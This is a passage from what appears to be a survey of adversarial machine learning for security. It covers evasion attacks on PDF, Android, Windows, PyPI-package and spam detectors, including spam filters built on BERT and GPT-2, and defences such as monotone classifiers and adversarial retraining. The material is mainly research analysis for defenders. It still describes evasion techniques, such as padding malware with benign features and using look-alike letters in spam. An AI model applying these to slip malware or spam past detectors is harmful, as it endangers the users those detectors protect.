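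In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDF files that was already in use. PDFrate uses information about a document, such as its size and author, and the number and positions of certain keywords. Inserting content into malicious files cut their scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%, according to Herzog and colleagues. At least half of the altered files would therefore have passed a detector with a threshold of 50%. PDFrate's developers had proposed a defence, but Šrndić and Laskov found that it worked only against the exact attack it was designed for.

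*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested more directly whether attacks on vectors can stand in for attacks on real files. If they can, a detector trained to resist altered vectors should also resist altered files. The researchers trained four PDF detectors on altered vectors and then attacked them with EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real PDF files. EvadeML uses the detector's scores to choose which altered files to develop further. It also checks that the files still do harm by opening them in a sandbox, an isolated test system.

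| Detector | Features | Did training on altered vectors protect against EvadeML? |
|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 binary, document structure | Not adequately |
| Hidost | 961 binary, document structure | Not adequately |
| PDFrate copy | 135 real-valued, document content | Yes |
| PDFrate copy with yes-or-no features | 135 binary, document content | Yes |

The two PDFrate copies produced the same result, so binary features alone do not explain the failures. The kind of information the features record seems to matter more. SL2013 and Hidost record which paths connect the objects inside a PDF. Both learned to resist EvadeML when the researchers trained them on its output, so the problem was the simulated attack, not the detectors.

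Tong and colleagues solved this problem by identifying conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without disabling the malware. For example, deleting the tag that marks a script is a tiny change to the vector but may stop the attack from working. Standard statistical methods did not identify these features, so they developed their own algorithm. Once the simulated attacker could not change conserved features, training on altered vectors protected the structure-based detectors too.

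Restricting the simulated attacker produced a stronger detector, probably because an unrestricted attacker often deletes the features that reveal the malware. Training on the resulting vectors teaches the detector to rely less on those features, even though real malware has to keep them.

Detectors trained on the output of EvadeML, the real attack, were also fragile against other real attacks. Those trained on the simulated attack, using vectors with conserved features, withstood these attacks, including ones that could get around the conserved features. The evidence comes from one file format and one type of model, the support vector machine, but it contradicts any general claim that a feature-space attack is automatically a worst case.

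### Programs that behave differently on each run

The detectors discussed so far use static analysis, so the same file always has the same vector. A behavioural detector runs the program in a sandbox and records the sequence of system functions it calls. *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) points out that the same malware can produce significantly different sequences on different runs. A change that disguises the malware in one run may therefore fail in the next.

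An earlier attack on such detectors was judged successful whenever the altered sequence fooled the model. Digregorio and colleagues found in early experiments that fooling the model this way was not enough to evade a whole detection system. They therefore recorded several runs of each malicious program to allow for variation between runs. They tried using the longest recording and, separately, looking for additions that would work on several recordings at once. They then altered the program accordingly, ran it again, and counted a success only if the detector classified the new recording as benign.

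As in the Android experiment, the attack only added content, because the researchers assumed that deleting or changing existing function calls would damage the malware. The position of an added call also mattered, because the two target detectors were recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence in order. An added call may disrupt a suspicious series in one position but have no effect in another.

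The attack succeeded up to 99% of the time, both on recorded sequences and on altered programs when they were run again. It added an average of 27 calls. In the best case, an attack that allowed for variation between runs therefore worked almost as well on real programs as in the feature space. However, only 89% of the altered programs kept their original behaviour. The analysis, which Digregorio and colleagues describe as preliminary, covers only two detectors in one sandbox.

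### Attackers who learn a strategy

Pierazzi's attacker knew every weight in the detector. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines how well an attacker can do when it sees only whether the target classifies an app as malicious or benign.

An attack's success depends on which changes are available and on how the attacker chooses among them. Researchers often introduce a new set of changes and a new way of choosing at the same time, so a higher success rate might only mean that the new set of changes was better. To compare attacks more fairly, McFadden and colleagues gave each one the same collection of benign code and the same access to the target.

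The REPLICANT attack uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards which actions tend to succeed. At each step, it either adds a piece of code to the malicious app or submits the app to the detector. It learns its strategy on a substitute detector, then applies that strategy to the real target. The substitute is trained on different data from the target and may also use a different type of model or different features.

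REPLICANT succeeded 78.8% of the time on average across seven Android detectors and three feature sets. This is a relative improvement of 20.9% to 39.2% over earlier leading attacks, which implies that they succeeded about 57% to 65% of the time. REPLICANT also needed the fewest queries.

An attacker could instead alter apps until they fool the substitute and hope that they also fool the target. Reusing the learned strategy rather than the altered apps gave a relative increase of 82% in the success rate. Unlike an app that has already been built, a strategy can adapt to the target's verdicts.

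The average of 78.8% is lower than the 100% that Pierazzi and colleagues report, but the two studies used different detectors and data, and the 100% figure leaves out apps that the software failed to alter. In REPLICANT's tests, keeping a detector's weights and scores secret did not prevent most evasions. The attacker still needs a collection of usable code and has to know in advance which features each piece adds. McFadden and colleagues also used the attack to train more resistant detectors.

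### Messages that still have to persuade

Spammers face similar constraints, but a person has to read the result. The message must be readable and believable, keep the offer and a working link or phone number, and arrive as the spammer wrote it. The control characters that Salman and colleagues tried failed the last requirement.

The inverse-mapping problem is easier to solve for messages than for programs. If an evasive vector contains the word "university", a spammer can add that word to the message. Pierazzi and colleagues list no side effects for an earlier attack that replaced characters and words in text. Such an attack would have side effects if the filter also measured features such as message length.

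Tang and Li worked backwards from vectors to messages. They altered the vectors of spam emails until a simple filter passed them, then looked for words that had contributed most to the change and occurred only in legitimate mail. Their software had reduced words to stems, which can be ambiguous, since "univers" could come from "university" or "universal". They then added the words they had found to spam and tested it on filters based on the language models GPT-2 and BERT.

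Tang and Li also put the words into complete sentences to make the additions less suspicious to readers. They expected this to work better against language models too, which take account of word order. They tried placing the additions at the start, after each of the first three sentences and at the end. Placing them later makes them less noticeable to the recipient.

Both filters proved vulnerable, but their design makes it hard to interpret the effect of where the text was added. They processed at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) per message. If they kept the first 32, as is usual, text added at the end of a longer email would not have affected the classification, while a long sentence at the beginning could have pushed most of the original spam past the limit. The attack might then have succeeded because the filter did not process the spam's offer, rather than because the new words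 outweighed it. A filter that processed the whole email might resist the attack better.

Tang and Li added text without rewording the spam. A spammer could instead ask a language model to rewrite the entire message, which might remove suspicious phrases without leaving odd additions or misspellings. Li and Vorobeychik's measure assigns the spammer little or no penalty for replacing words with acceptable substitutes. But the new version would still need to make the same offer and give the recipient a way to respond, so a filter could still check the link, the phone number and the sender.

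## Detectors whose score cannot fall when content is added

Many of the attacks described so far only add content, so that benign evidence outweighs the malicious evidence. A monotone detector prevents this because adding a feature can never lower its malice score.

### Why additions cannot succeed

Let f(x) be the score of a feature vector x, and suppose the detector flags any item that scores at least τ. Write x ≤ x′ if no entry of x′ is smaller than the same entry of x. The detector is monotone if

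x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Suppose the detector flags a malicious item with feature vector x, so its score f(x) is at least the threshold τ. An additive attack can raise entries of the vector but not lower them, so the altered vector x′ satisfies x ≤ x′ in every entry. Since the score never falls when entries rise, f(x′) ≥ f(x) ≥ τ, and the detector flags the altered item too.

The proof holds for any number of additions, even if the attacker knows every weight. Gimenez and colleagues prove the same result for real programs, provided that both the classifier and the feature extractor are monotone. The feature extractor is monotone if nothing the attacker can do to the file lowers the value of any feature.

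### What the guarantee costs

Suppose a linear detector flags any app that scores at least 2. The features and weights are invented.

| Feature | Ordinary weight | Non-negative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sends text messages | +2 | +2 |
| Reads the phone's identity number | +1 | +1 |
| Shows a map | −1 | 0 |
| Takes card payments | −1 | 0 |

A malicious app with the first two features scores 3. If its author adds a map and card payments, the score falls to 1 and the app gets through. With the non-negative weights, the score stays at 3.

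A harmless taxi app that has all four features scores 1 with the ordinary weights and passes, but scores 3 with the non-negative ones, which is a false alarm. Raising the threshold above 3 would clear the taxi app but also let the original malware through. Any detector that uses only these four features must flag both the taxi app and the altered malware or pass both, because they have the same vector. To avoid both errors, the developer has to find another feature that distinguishes the two apps.

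### When monotonicity is necessary

Gimenez and colleagues call a detector robust if no change available to the attacker can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one. A detector can meet this definition without a monotone score. For example, if additions can lower a score from 5 to 3 but no further, and the threshold is 2, every additive attack fails.

Their converse result therefore depends on transforming the features. For every detector that is robust against a given set of changes, some transformation makes it monotone in the transformed features. The published proof assumes that the changes never lower a robust detector's score. The definition of robustness doesn't require this, but the argument works if the score is simply the verdict, 1 or 0. The theorem gives little help in building a detector, since the transformation could be the original detector's output.

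*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies the reverse problem, in which applicants hide unfavourable information, such as a poor test score, and others may lack that information for innocent reasons. It shows that any classifier can be replaced by one that gives each applicant the same result as the original but removes any benefit from hiding information.

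Any detector has a monotone counterpart, which flags an item exactly when the original would still flag it after every possible addition. The counterpart catches the same malware that the original would catch under the strongest additive attack, and it never flags a benign item that the original would pass. If every attacker adapts perfectly, the counterpart is therefore at least as good as the original. If many attackers do not adapt, the original may catch more malware.

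### Training without negative weights

In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) made models monotone by setting any negative weight to zero after each training step. Benign features still help set the model's threshold during training, but they cannot lower the score of a new item. The defence reduced evasion to almost 0% for malware and exactly 0% for spam, even though the simulated attackers knew the models and could add as much content as they liked.

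Fleshman and colleagues expected to lose some accuracy on unaltered items and accepted this because an undefended detector may catch almost nothing under attack. The loss can look small on Drebin features. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* describes a network with no negative weights that missed 6.29% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.75%. A version that penalised negative weights instead of banning them did worse on every measure. Later tests on newer apps showed a much larger loss.

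### A monotone detector for Windows programs

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) first examined which features an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. They started with about 200,000 features of Windows programs, drawn from static analysis and from running the programs in a sandbox. They dropped features that an attacker could easily change in either direction, such as network addresses and header details, and kept about 100,000.

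Some features became monotone only after the researchers redefined them:

- A digital signature from a trusted company suggests that a program is benign. An attacker can remove a signature but can rarely obtain one, so the feature is 1 if the signature is missing.
- An attacker can easily import a library in a different way, so a single feature covers both ways of importing it.
- Switching from one packer to another would turn one feature off and another on, so a single feature records whether the program uses any packer.
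- Counts became a series of yes-or-no features, such as "opened at least 32 files". Opening more files can turn these features on but never off.

They then trained an ensemble of decision trees with software that keeps the score from falling when any feature's value increases. The data covered 1.1 million programs that VirusTotal scanned between 2011 and 2014. For each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000.

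At an FPR of about 1%, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware on average, compared with 74.6% for ordinary trees that used all the features. Incer and colleagues call this difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. It ranged from 8 points in July 2013 to 20 in June 2014. Because the monotone detector also used fewer features, the comparison does not show how much of the loss came from dropping features and how much from the monotone rule. The researchers did not attack either detector, so the evidence for robustness is the proof and their judgement of what attackers can change.

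Incer and colleagues recovered most of the loss by running both detectors and flagging a program if either one did. To keep the combined false positive rate at about 1%, each detector needed a stricter threshold. In one test, the monotone detector caught 56% of malware on its own and the pair caught 73%, almost as much as the ordinary detector alone. Adding content could hide at most the 17% that only the ordinary detector caught.

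Microsoft added monotone models to its antivirus service in late 2018. They catch less malware overall than its ordinary models, so the company runs both kinds. By Microsoft's own count, one of the monotone models protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else in the service catches. But Microsoft feeds the results of all its models into a further model, which, unlike the "either one" rule, does not automatically preserve the guarantee, because the ordinary models' scores can still fall.

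Microsoft's monotone models ignore certificates because some malware authors impersonate legitimate businesses to obtain trusted ones, and attackers have used signed ransomware against industrial companies. Incer and colleagues instead trusted only well-known signers with at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data. Under that rule, an attacker would gain nothing from a certificate in the name of an obscure business, but could still benefit from one stolen from a trusted signer.

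### Learning which features are safe

Incer and colleagues had to examine the features by hand. Gimenez and colleagues tried to learn safe features from examples of attacks, using a method called ERDALT. If an attacker replaces a call to CreateFile with the near-equivalent CreateFileEx, the count of the first falls by 1 and the count of the second rises by 1, so neither count is safe by itself. Their sum does not change, so a monotone detector can use it.

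ERDALT learns weighted sums of the original features in a linear layer and passes them to a monotone network. Training rewards correct verdicts and penalises the linear layer whenever an example attack lowers one of its outputs. Because the effects of changes add up in a linear layer, if no single change lowers any output, no series of changes can either.

This guarantee holds only if changes to a file can affect its feature vector in a finite number of ways, all known to the developer during training. Real changes often fail this condition because the same edit can affect the features of different files differently. Gimenez and colleagues therefore claim only that ERDALT is empirically robust.

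Using EMBER features, they compared it with adversarial training and with feature selection, which keeps only the features that none of the example attacks lowered. Every defence had the same 1,033 altered files to learn from. They then tried eight black-box attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for unaltered files and the share of the 200 files that the detector still caught under all eight attacks.

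| Defence | Model | ROC area | Files that never evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Neural network | 91.6% | 82% |
| None | Boosted decision trees | 97.5% | 75% |
| Feature selection | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| Feature selection | Monotone boosted trees | 86.7% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | Boosted decision trees | 97.6% | about 95% |
| ERDALT | Neural network | 93.0% | 96% |
| ERDALT and adversarial training | Neural network | 85.5% | 100% |

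ERDALT improved the neural network on both measures, but a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, did better on both when used with feature selection. Adversarially trained trees were about as robust as ERDALT and separated the classes better. With 200 files, a difference of one percentage point is only two files. Each attack had just 60 seconds per file, so an attacker with more time might succeed more often.

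The random forest with selected features was not monotone, so its perfect result against these eight attacks does not guarantee robustness to others. The monotone trees were equally robust but had a much lower area under the ROC curve.

### How MalSets combines evidence

Herzog and colleagues argue that monotone detectors lose so much accuracy partly because of how they combine features. They designed an Android detector, MalSets, that combines features differently.

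The first layer of a simple neural network adds up weights for the features present, as a linear model does. Herzog and colleagues call these sums channels. Benign features can hide malware in two ways. They can add negative weights to a channel that indicates malware, which cancels the evidence. They can also raise channels that indicate a benign app until these outweigh the others.

MalSets first processes each feature separately, giving it a value in every channel. It then takes the largest value in each channel instead of the sum. If S is the original set of features and o is the added set, then for every channel

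r(S and o together) = the larger of r(S) and r(o), so it is at least r(S)

An added feature can therefore raise a channel's value but never lower it. The final layer's weights must also be non-negative, because otherwise a high value in some channel could count as evidence that the app is benign.

An invented example shows why both steps matter. The detector flags any input that scores at least 2. One malicious feature has the value 3 in channel A and 0 in channel B. The attacker adds three benign features, each with the value −1 in A and 2 in B.

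| | Before the attack | After, using sums | After, using maxima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Channel B | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Score with final weights 1 and −1 | 3 | −6 | 1 |
| Score with final weights 1 and 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Only the combination of maxima and non-negative final weights still flags the malware. In experiments, a white-box attacker succeeded every time against a simple network with negative weights removed from only its final layer, and 96.5% of the time against a version of MalSets that took maxima but had an ordinary final layer.

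Sums are safe if every value in every channel is zero or more, as in MalSets. Maxima still gave a higher F1, 0.384 compared with 0.363 for sums. One possible reason is that many weak signals can add up, so a long list of harmless features may look like one strong sign of malware.

MalSets also has no fixed feature list. A general-purpose language model turns each text string from the app into 3,072 numbers, and a small trained network turns those into 200 channels. The detector can therefore process strings that never appeared in training, which made up 85% of the distinct strings in the test period.

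Checking for more strings also reduces the taxi-app problem. A monotone detector has to score a benign app at least as high as a malicious one if the benign app contains every feature of the malware that the detector checks. Herzog and colleagues estimate that this applies to 32% of malware with a list of 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000 and 3% with every string.

### How MalSets performed

Herzog and colleagues used Hypercube, a collection of 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, with about nine benign apps for every malicious one. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021, adjusted them on apps from the first half of 2022, and reported results for the next 30 months. Each month, they updated each detector with the correct labels of 400 apps, usually those the detector was least certain about.

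Five simulated attackers could add up to 100 pieces of benign code to each malicious app. The weakest chose pieces at random from all the available code, and another chose at random from the pieces that would change the features the detector uses. Two attackers adjusted their choices in response to the detector's output. The strongest knew the whole model and always chose the piece that lowered the score most. The researchers calculated the results from the recorded effect of each piece of code instead of rebuilding every app.

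The next table combines two tests. In the first, the white-box attacker altered malware every month, but the altered apps never entered the training data. In the second, the attacker altered every malicious app, and analysts could label altered apps for the monthly updates.

| Detector | Monotone? | F1, no attack | White-box attack success, first test | F1 under attack, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
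| MalSets | Yes | 0.384 | 0% | 0.384 |
| MalSets with an ordinary final layer | No | 0.481 | 96.5% | 0.367 |
| Network of Grosse and colleagues | No | 0.375 | 100% | 0.174 |
| The same network, non-negative weights | Yes | 0.131 | 0% | 0.131 |
| Drebin | No | 0.305 | 100% | 0.000 |
| Drebin, non-negative weights | Yes | 0.236 | 0% | 0.236 |
| Monotone trees, after Incer and colleagues | Yes | 0.239 | 0% | 0.239 |

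None of the five attackers evaded a monotone detector. The proof implies this, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software worked as intended. The F1 scores are more informative. Even without an attack, MalSets scored much higher than the other monotone detectors and slightly higher than the unprotected network of Grosse and colleagues. Its F1 was still low, and F1 does not show whether the errors were mostly missed malware or false alarms.

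The choice between MalSets and its version with an ordinary final layer depends on the attackers and on which apps analysts label each month. Without an attack, the ordinary version's F1 was almost 0.1 higher. Under attack, it did nearly as well as MalSets when analysts could label altered apps. But its F1 fell to 0.023 when altered apps never entered the training data, and to 0.303 when the attacker kept adding code until the detector's confidence was too high for the app to be sent to an analyst.

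Herzog and colleagues say that MalSets loses the least performance in exchange for security, because its F1 is 20% lower than that of its ordinary version. The drop is 23% for Drebin, 37% for the trees and 65% for the network of Grosse and colleagues. In absolute terms, however, MalSets loses 0.097 and Drebin only 0.069. Much of the advantage of MalSets comes from the higher F1 of its ordinary version. The results also cover only one app store, which the researchers chose because they consider Hypercube the least biased public collection.

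### Removal, substitution and disguise

A monotone score can still fall when content is removed. In the four-feature example, hiding the call that sends text messages lowers the malware's score from 3 to 1 whether or not the weights are non-negative. Herzog and colleagues say that MalSets withstands the removal of benign features, but monotonicity does not guarantee that it will. A feature that is common in benign apps may set the highest value in some channel, and removing it would then lower the score.

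Taking maxima may also make some removals more effective. At most 200 features, one per channel, determine an app's score in MalSets. An attacker who could disguise the most important of these features would reduce their channels to the next-highest values. Herzog and colleagues did not test removal, and they describe removing malicious features from working malware as an open problem.

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) compares monotone detectors with detectors trained to resist both insertions and deletions. It measures the share of 3,461 malicious PDFs whose verdict provably stays the same under any change of a given kind. The monotone detectors did better against insertions, but the detectors trained on both did well against both kinds of change and were more robust against unrestricted attackers.

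The guarantee also does not cover substitution unless the developer combines the interchangeable features, as Incer and colleagues did with imports. It does not cover packing either. Fleshman and colleagues leave packing out of their tests and suggest running packed programs to see what they do. Monotonicity also does not prevent poisoning. Herzog and colleagues warn that an attacker could add malicious features to benign training apps, which might train the detector to ignore those features.

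### Measured quantities that fall when content grows

An attacker can evade a monotone classifier just by adding content if some of the classifier's features are shares or averages. Suppose 200 of a program's 1,000 bytes have a value that is common in malware. Their share is 20%, and a weight of 10 on the share adds 2 to the score, just enough to flag the program. If the attacker adds 1,000 bytes with other values, the share drops to 10% and adds only 1 to the score. The program is no longer flagged, even though the weight is positive and the attacker removed nothing.

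Gimenez and colleagues' results on EMBER, which includes many such shares, fit this explanation. Their monotone network withstood the attacks on 71.5% of files, compared with 82% for the ordinary network. Adding the linear layer that learns safe combinations raised the monotone network's figure to 96%.

A developer can sometimes replace a feature that measures a share with one that measures a count, since adding bytes never lowers a count. But large benign programs also have high counts, so a monotone detector may raise more false alarms on them. Gimenez and colleagues instead chose 40 features that are hard to reduce without a program's source code, such as the number of imported functions and the total entropy of a section. With these features, no attack succeeded against monotone boosted trees, but their area under the ROC curve was only 76.2%. An ordinary random forest with the same features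 reached 94.6% and withstood the attacks on 98.5% of files. Gimenez and colleagues considered the random forest the better compromise.

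## Training a detector on evasive examples

A monotone detector resists added content because it ignores evidence that an item is benign. In adversarial training, the detector learns from altered malicious examples and can still use that evidence.

### The min-max problem

McFadden and colleagues state the general form of adversarial training as a min-max problem:

minimise over φ: the average over training items x of [the maximum over x′ in Δ(x) of loss(f(x′), y)]

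φ stands for the adjustable parameters of the detector f, y is the item's correct label, and the loss measures how wrong the detector's output is. Δ(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the attacker could produce. The inner maximisation finds the version with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss.

This form lets the attacker alter any item, which makes sense for images. In spam filtering and malware detection, only the malicious class has a reason to evade. Li and Vorobeychik therefore minimise a different total:

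loss under attack = sum over benign x of loss(x, benign) + sum over malicious x of loss(A(x), malicious) + penalty for large weights

A(x) is the version of x that the attacker chooses to send, as in the model of Dalvi and colleagues. Li and Vorobeychik treat each malicious training item as a separate attacker who would prefer to send the original and changes it only to evade the detector. This attacker weighs getting a benign-looking score against that preference for the original. Li and Vorobeychik consider the min-max form too pessimistic because it assumes that the attacker simply maximises the detector's loss.

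### Why false alarms can rise

Altered malware looks more like benign software than the original did. To catch it, the detector has to move its boundary towards benign software, and it may flag some benign programs as a result.

Suppose that out of 1,000 benign files, 400 score 0, 300 score 1, 200 score 2, 80 score 3 and 20 score 4. Malicious files are spread evenly over scores 5 to 9. A threshold of 5 separates the classes perfectly until malware authors learn to lower their files' scores by 2. The table shows the options after that (all the numbers are invented).

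| Threshold | FPR | Altered malware missed | Errors with 1,000 malicious files | Errors with 10 malicious files | Errors with 10 malicious files, each miss counted 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 40% | 400 | 4 | 80 |
| 4 | 2% | 20% | 220 | 22 | 60 |
| 3 | 10% | 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Training chooses the threshold with the fewest errors. With equal classes, that threshold is 3, which catches all the altered malware at an FPR of 10%. With only 10 malicious files, the threshold stays at 5, so adversarial training changes nothing and 40% of the altered malware gets through. Counting each miss 20 times moves the threshold to 4, and counting it 100 times moves it to 3, the same as with equal classes. When malware is rare, the weight on the malicious class therefore largely determines both robustness and the number of false alarms. In the company's stream of a million files, even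 an FPR of 2% means about 20,000 false alarms.

Another problem arises when the training set has few malicious files. A developer can make many altered copies of each one, and the detector learns about the alterations from them, but the copies add no new kinds of malware.

The developer also has to decide whether to replace the original examples with altered ones or train on both. Replacing them can make the detector miss attacks, because many real attackers alter nothing. The adversary-aware filter of Dalvi and colleagues had this weakness. It passed unaltered spam because it was designed on the assumption that spammers would disguise such messages.

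Several detectors in earlier sections had higher FPRs after adversarial training. In the Android tests of Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, every adversarially trained detector had at least twice the FPR of the undefended network. Salman and colleagues retrained their best SMS filter, based on BERT, on altered spam. Its TPR on ordinary messages barely changed, from 98.9% to 98.7%, but its FPR rose from 0.30% to 0.82%. If 5% of messages are spam, the share of flagged messages that are legitimate rises from one in 18 to one in seven, though Salman and colleagues call the increase in FPR marginal.

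### How much altered malware to include

In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) directly varied the amount of altered malware in an experiment on malicious packages in PyPI, the public repository from which programmers download Python packages. Attackers publish packages there with malicious code hidden inside. The detector is an ensemble of decision trees with one yes-or-no feature and 383 numerical ones, such as counts of calls to sensitive functions.

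The simulated attacker rewrites a package's source code without breaking it, for example by disguising text strings, renaming functions or adding useless code. It uses the detector's score to choose among the changes. Montaruli and colleagues trained and tested on a public collection of 3,190 malicious and 3,368 benign packages. The table shows the true positive rate (TPR) at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%.

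| Detector | Unaltered packages | Altered packages |
|---|---|---|
| GuardDog, a tool with fixed rules | 6.6% | 1.0% |
| Single decision tree | 69.1% | 4.6% |
| Random forest | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Boosted trees | 95.3% | 24.3% |
| Boosted trees, adversarial training | 95.6% | 86.8% |

The researchers ran the attack again on the retrained detector, which is a harder test than reusing packages altered to fool the old one. The attack used the same kinds of alteration as in training, so the 86.8% is weak evidence of how the detector would handle other kinds.

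They also tested the detector on 122,398 package releases that appeared on PyPI over 80 days in late 2024. Only 354 of these, or 0.3%, were malicious. The researchers added altered packages to the training data, starting with those the detector still scored as most malicious. All versions of the detector ran at a false positive rate of about 1%.

| Share of altered packages added to training | Malicious releases found | False alarms |
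|---|---|---|
| None | 242 | 1,210 |
| 10% | 223 | 1,219 |
| 20% | 246 | 1,210 |
| 50% | 237 | 1,218 |
| 90% | 220 | 1,217 |
| 100% | 146 | 1,219 |

Because the FPR is fixed, the harm from adversarial training appears here as missed malware instead of extra false alarms. The sudden drop between 90% and 100% may be due to the order in which packages were added. The last ones were the best disguised, so they probably looked most like benign packages.

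Of the ten shares the researchers tried, only the 20% share did better than no adversarial training, and only by four releases. They chose that share because it did best on these same releases, so the small gain may be luck. The retrained detector found 65 releases that used some form of disguise, compared with 59 for the ordinary one, but it found two fewer undisguised releases. About three quarters of the malware that either version found was undisguised, which limits how much adversarial training could help.

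A later stream of 91,949 releases from spring 2025, 216 of them malicious, provides an independent check. The next table shows how many of the 216 each version found, again at an FPR of about 1%.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Public collection | 147 | 153 |
| Public collection and the 2024 stream | 167 | 180 |

Adversarial training helped in both rows, but adding recent real packages helped more. Montaruli and colleagues set the final detector to an FPR of 0.1% for use by PyPI's staff, who had abandoned an earlier malware scanner because of its false alarms. Each day, the detector found about 2.5 malicious releases and raised 2.2 false alarms. Over the 37 days, it found roughly 92 of the 216 malicious releases and so missed more than half.

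### Retraining until the attacker has nothing new

Montaruli and colleagues generated altered packages once and retrained once. The new detector has weaknesses of its own, which the attacker can look for in turn. Li and Vorobeychik argue that a single round of retraining offers little protection, and they repeat the process in a loop called RAD:

1. Train the detector on the original data.
2. For each malicious original, work out which version the attacker would send to evade the current detector.
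3. Add every version that is not yet in the training data, label it malicious, and retrain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new versions appear.

Binary features allow only a finite number of vectors, so the loop must eventually stop. In the experiments, it stopped after 5 to 20 rounds.

Li and Vorobeychik prove that the loss the final detector was trained on is an upper bound on the lowest achievable loss under attack:

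loss on benign items and on all versions of the malware ≥ loss on benign items and on the versions the attacker now chooses ≥ lowest possible loss under attack

Both sides also include the same penalty for large weights. The first step works because the loop has stopped, so the version the attacker would now choose is already in the training data. Suppose an email has three versions with losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Training counts all three, for a total of 0.8, while the attacker can send only one and cause a loss of at most 0.5. If training makes the total small, the loss under attack must be small too. However, the proof does not show that the detector is the best possible, and the bound gets looser as versions accumulate.

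The loop also changes the class ratio. If a tenth of the original data is malicious, ten rounds can raise the ratio from one malicious item for every nine benign ones to as many as eleven for every nine. Removing some altered examples or giving them less weight could restore the old ratio, but Li and Vorobeychik warn that this invalidates the bound. A developer could instead give every benign error a fixed extra weight from the start. The same weight then appears on both sides of the inequality, so the proof still holds, but for a loss that counts false alarms more heavily.

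A more serious limitation is that the bound assumes the developer can find the attacker's best evasion. This is NP-hard in many models, and the bound does not apply to real attackers if they find better evasions than the simulated attacker does. Li and Vorobeychik use a greedy search that repeatedly picks a random feature and changes it to the value that helps the attacker most. In their tests, the search rarely missed the best evasion once it was run from several random starting points. They also prove a weaker bound that allows for these misses.

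### RAD on spam

*A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) compared RAD with the exact optimisation method on Enron emails, using 30 binary features. RAD was almost as good and much faster. It also worked with 2,000 features, far more than the exact method can handle.

In the larger tests, the researchers applied RAD to naive Bayes, logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks. The ordinary filters did badly when the attacker's penalty for making alterations was low, while the retrained filters did almost equally well whatever the penalty. RAD still worked when the penalty followed a different formula from the one used in training. The researchers found similar results with images of handwritten digits, and the retrained classifiers did about as well as the ordinary ones on unaltered digits. However, image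 results are weaker evidence about spam filters with binary features.

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen also tested RAD against people. In an earlier experiment, volunteers had rewritten ten spam and phishing emails to get them past a filter, and the researchers had built a model of how they did this. A filter retrained on the model's output caught more of the volunteers' rewrites than an ordinary filter did. The volunteers were also much less successful than the automated attacks, so the researchers suggested that tests using such attacks probably overestimate the danger in many settings. Ten emails are limited evidence for that conclusion, and volunteers in a study have less practice than professional spammers.

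### Does the protection carry over to other attacks?

Salman and colleagues retrained the BERT filter on every kind of alteration used in the test. To test it on unfamiliar alterations, they retrained another copy on just two kinds, inserted letters and invisible characters. The table shows the share of altered spam that each version caught.

| Alteration | No adversarial training | Trained on two kinds | Trained on all kinds |
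|---|---|---|---|
| Added space | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Deleted letter | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Look-alike letters | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

The partly trained filter stayed within 2.3 percentage points of the fully trained one on visible alterations it had not seen, but was 19.8 points behind on look-alike letters. Salman and colleagues conclude that protection extends to other alterations in the same family but not fully to those in a different one.

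The first half of that conclusion is less well supported than it looks from the numbers, because the filter already handled visible alterations well before any adversarial training and had little left to gain. For added spaces, training on two kinds of alteration closed half of the gap between no adversarial training and full adversarial training. For look-alike letters, where the filter started from a much lower level, it closed about two thirds of the gap, so the protection did carry over to them.

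The researchers also tested the retrained filter on the same messages they had used before retraining. An attacker who looked for weaknesses in the retrained filter, as in the Python study, might evade it more often.

The divide is sharper for malware detectors. Li and colleagues trained some versions of their monthly-updated Windows detector on altered images of programs and others on modified programs. Neither kind of training gave any protection against the other kind of attack.

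The monthly updates raise a further question about which data to alter. The detector learns from a large set of older, labelled files and a small set of recent ones:

total loss = loss on older files + λ₁ × loss on recent files + λ₂ × difference between the two sets

The last term measures how easily a second network can tell older files from recent ones using the features the detector extracts. Keeping it small helps the detector apply what it learned from older files to recent ones. For adversarial training, Li and colleagues replaced the recent files with altered versions, and in some defences they altered the older files too.

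Against altered images, changing only the recent data left an average attack success rate of 28.6%, while changing both the recent and older data reduced it to as little as 3.2%. Against modified programs, changing the recent files alone reduced the rate to 5.1%. Changing the older files as well lowered it by less than two more percentage points, but training took about 77 times as much computation and ordinary detection dropped sharply, as described earlier.

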